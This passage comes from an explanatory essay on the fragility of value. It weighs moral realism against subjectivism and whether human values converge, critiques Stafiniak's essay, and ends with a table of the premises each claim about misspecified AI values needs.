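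Forethought thinks such convergence is more likely if realism is true, but far from guaranteed. The correct view might strike most people as weird or even alien, because it doesn't depend on what they already want. If moral beliefs necessarily motivate, people may choose not to learn truths that would require sacrifices, much as some avoid being lectured about giving to charity. Otherwise, they may learn the truth and carry on as before.

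If subjectivism is true, what is good is closer to what people already want, but different people have less reason to end up wanting the same thing. In the simplest version, each person's current preferences set that person's standard. These preferences conflict, so society cannot converge on all of them. A subjectivist might appeal instead to what people would prefer after reflection. If there were one objectively correct way to reflect, it could lead everyone to the same preferences, but Forethought doubts that people drawn to subjectivism because they distrust objective correctness have much reason to believe in such a way.

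When each person reflects in their own way, agreeing on broad principles is not enough to make their ideals match. Two people might both become classical utilitarians and still disagree about which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. Forethought calls these open questions "free parameters". If there were ten of them, and two people had an independent 90% chance of agreeing on each, they would have only about a 35% chance of agreeing on all ten. When the best use of resources is far better than most others, one disagreement might make each person's ideal nearly worthless to the other.

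People who never agree can still trade. In one of Forethought's examples, most people would be almost fully satisfied with a common-sense utopia, while a minority wants as much total wellbeing as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy, and each group would get nearly everything it wanted. This works because the majority gains little from having more resources beyond a certain point. Two groups with linear preferences for different things would find such a deal harder to reach, unless one arrangement suited both, such as a society that was both very blissful and very wise.

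MacAskill used to think that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1% of what it could be. According to Forethought, arguments like these have moved him to between 5% and 10%. His estimate includes futures in which people deliberately aim at what is good, so it doesn't apply to the forecast claim, which is about futures that human values do not shape.

### Does fragility depend on anti-realism?

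*Deep Atheism, Existential Optimism, and the Fork in the Fragility of Value* (Stafiniak, 2026) argues most directly that the fragility of value depends on whether realism or subjectivism is true. It is an essay on a personal website, with Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, named as co-author. It has no authority beyond its argument, but it makes explicit what others only hint at. The essay argues that if value is just whatever evolution and culture happened to make people care about, nothing limits what minds can value, and most possible goals are worthless by human standards. It defends such a limit on the grounds that moral truths are facts about what it is to be a being with a perspective, which any such being could discover by reflection.

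The essay then presents a dilemma about whether human values would converge on reflection. People have held extremely different values, from those of Aztec priests who tortured children to please the rain god to those of Scandinavian social democrats. If reflection would lead all of these people to the same values, the "basin of attraction" (the range of starting points that lead to those values) must be enormous. Stafiniak infers that, in that case, value is not fragile.

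But a small target can have a large basin, meaning that many starting points lead to it. A marble dropped anywhere in a wide funnel reaches the narrow hole at the bottom, but one glued a centimetre from the hole never does. Forethought makes the same point with aircraft. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, yet aircraft are common because engineers aimed at flight. The size of the basin is relevant to the forecast claim, and to misspecification if the agent keeps reflecting, but not to how much value a future loses without novelty.

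The examples also all involve humans, and a machine might start outside the funnel. History doesn't show that even humans would converge on the truth. Stafiniak cites widening moral concern and declining tolerance for cruelty in many cultures. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* argues that a general historical trend towards agreement is not enough to defend realism, since people can come to agree for reasons unrelated to truth. Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church, which had endorsed polygamy. In 1890, under intense pressure from the US government, its president announced a divine revelation against it, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

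If human values would not converge, Stafiniak replies, there is no single target to miss, only a cloud of different ideals, and "you cannot be 'slightly off' from a cloud". This is a fair objection to treating "human values" as one definite thing, but a future can still fall outside the whole cloud. If every person's reflective standard valued endless replay at 0.08 or less, the replay would be nearly worthless by all of those standards, however much people disagreed about what was best. Where people do disagree, as Ruth and Omar did, value can be fragile relative to each person's standard. Some of the resulting losses would be political conflicts as well as failures of optimisation, but that does not make them any smaller.

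A realist can also reply that the target need not be what people converge on. There could be a single correct standard, as fragile as Yudkowsky thinks value is, that many people never accept.

The essay ends less optimistically than its title suggests. Stafiniak accepts that a powerful optimiser can pursue any objective, but denies that a fully *rational* agent can, meaning one that can evaluate its own goals and recognise others as having perspectives. Stafiniak's main fear is that a powerful system could make a monstrous set of values permanent. If those values were a flawed copy of human ones, this fear would be very close to the misspecification claim. So even on this realist account, the danger remains if an agent lacks the right kind of rationality or stops reflecting too soon.

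### The premises that remain

The table lists what each claim needs in addition to the view in the left-hand column. "Without holism" means that the values of separate features or parcels add up. The example of lives and trinkets showed that the misspecification claim does not presuppose the sensitivity claim. "The relevant people" are those whose preferences determine value, whether those are their actual preferences or the ones they would have on reflection.

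| View | Sensitivity | Misspecification | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism without holism | One feature supplies nearly all the value, or the best use of resources is far better than most others and scale cannot make up for a worse use | A powerful agent's flawed copy ranks a nearly worthless future highest, and the agent does not discover its mistake or does not care | Few of the agents likely to gain control would discover what is good and pursue it, and good things rarely arise by accident |
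| Realism with holism | The main goods are worth little unless nearly all of them are present together | The agent's copy leaves out or distorts one of these goods, its plans remove that good, and it does not discover its mistake or does not care | As for realism without holism, but an agent that discovers only some of the goods may still lose nearly everything |
| Subjectivism without holism | The relevant people give one feature nearly all the weight, or they strongly prefer one use of resources and scale cannot make up for a worse use | A powerful agent's flawed copy ranks highest a future that the relevant people consider nearly worthless, and the standard does not change if the agent changes what people want | Few of the agents likely to gain control share the relevant preferences, the standard does not shift to those agents' own preferences, and what the relevant people want rarely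 arises by accident |
| Subjectivism with holism | The relevant people have settled preferences on which the main goods are worth little apart | The agent's copy leaves out or distorts one of these goods, its plans remove that good, and the standard does not change if the agent changes what people want | As for subjectivism without holism, but an agent that shares only some of the preferences may still lose nearly everything |
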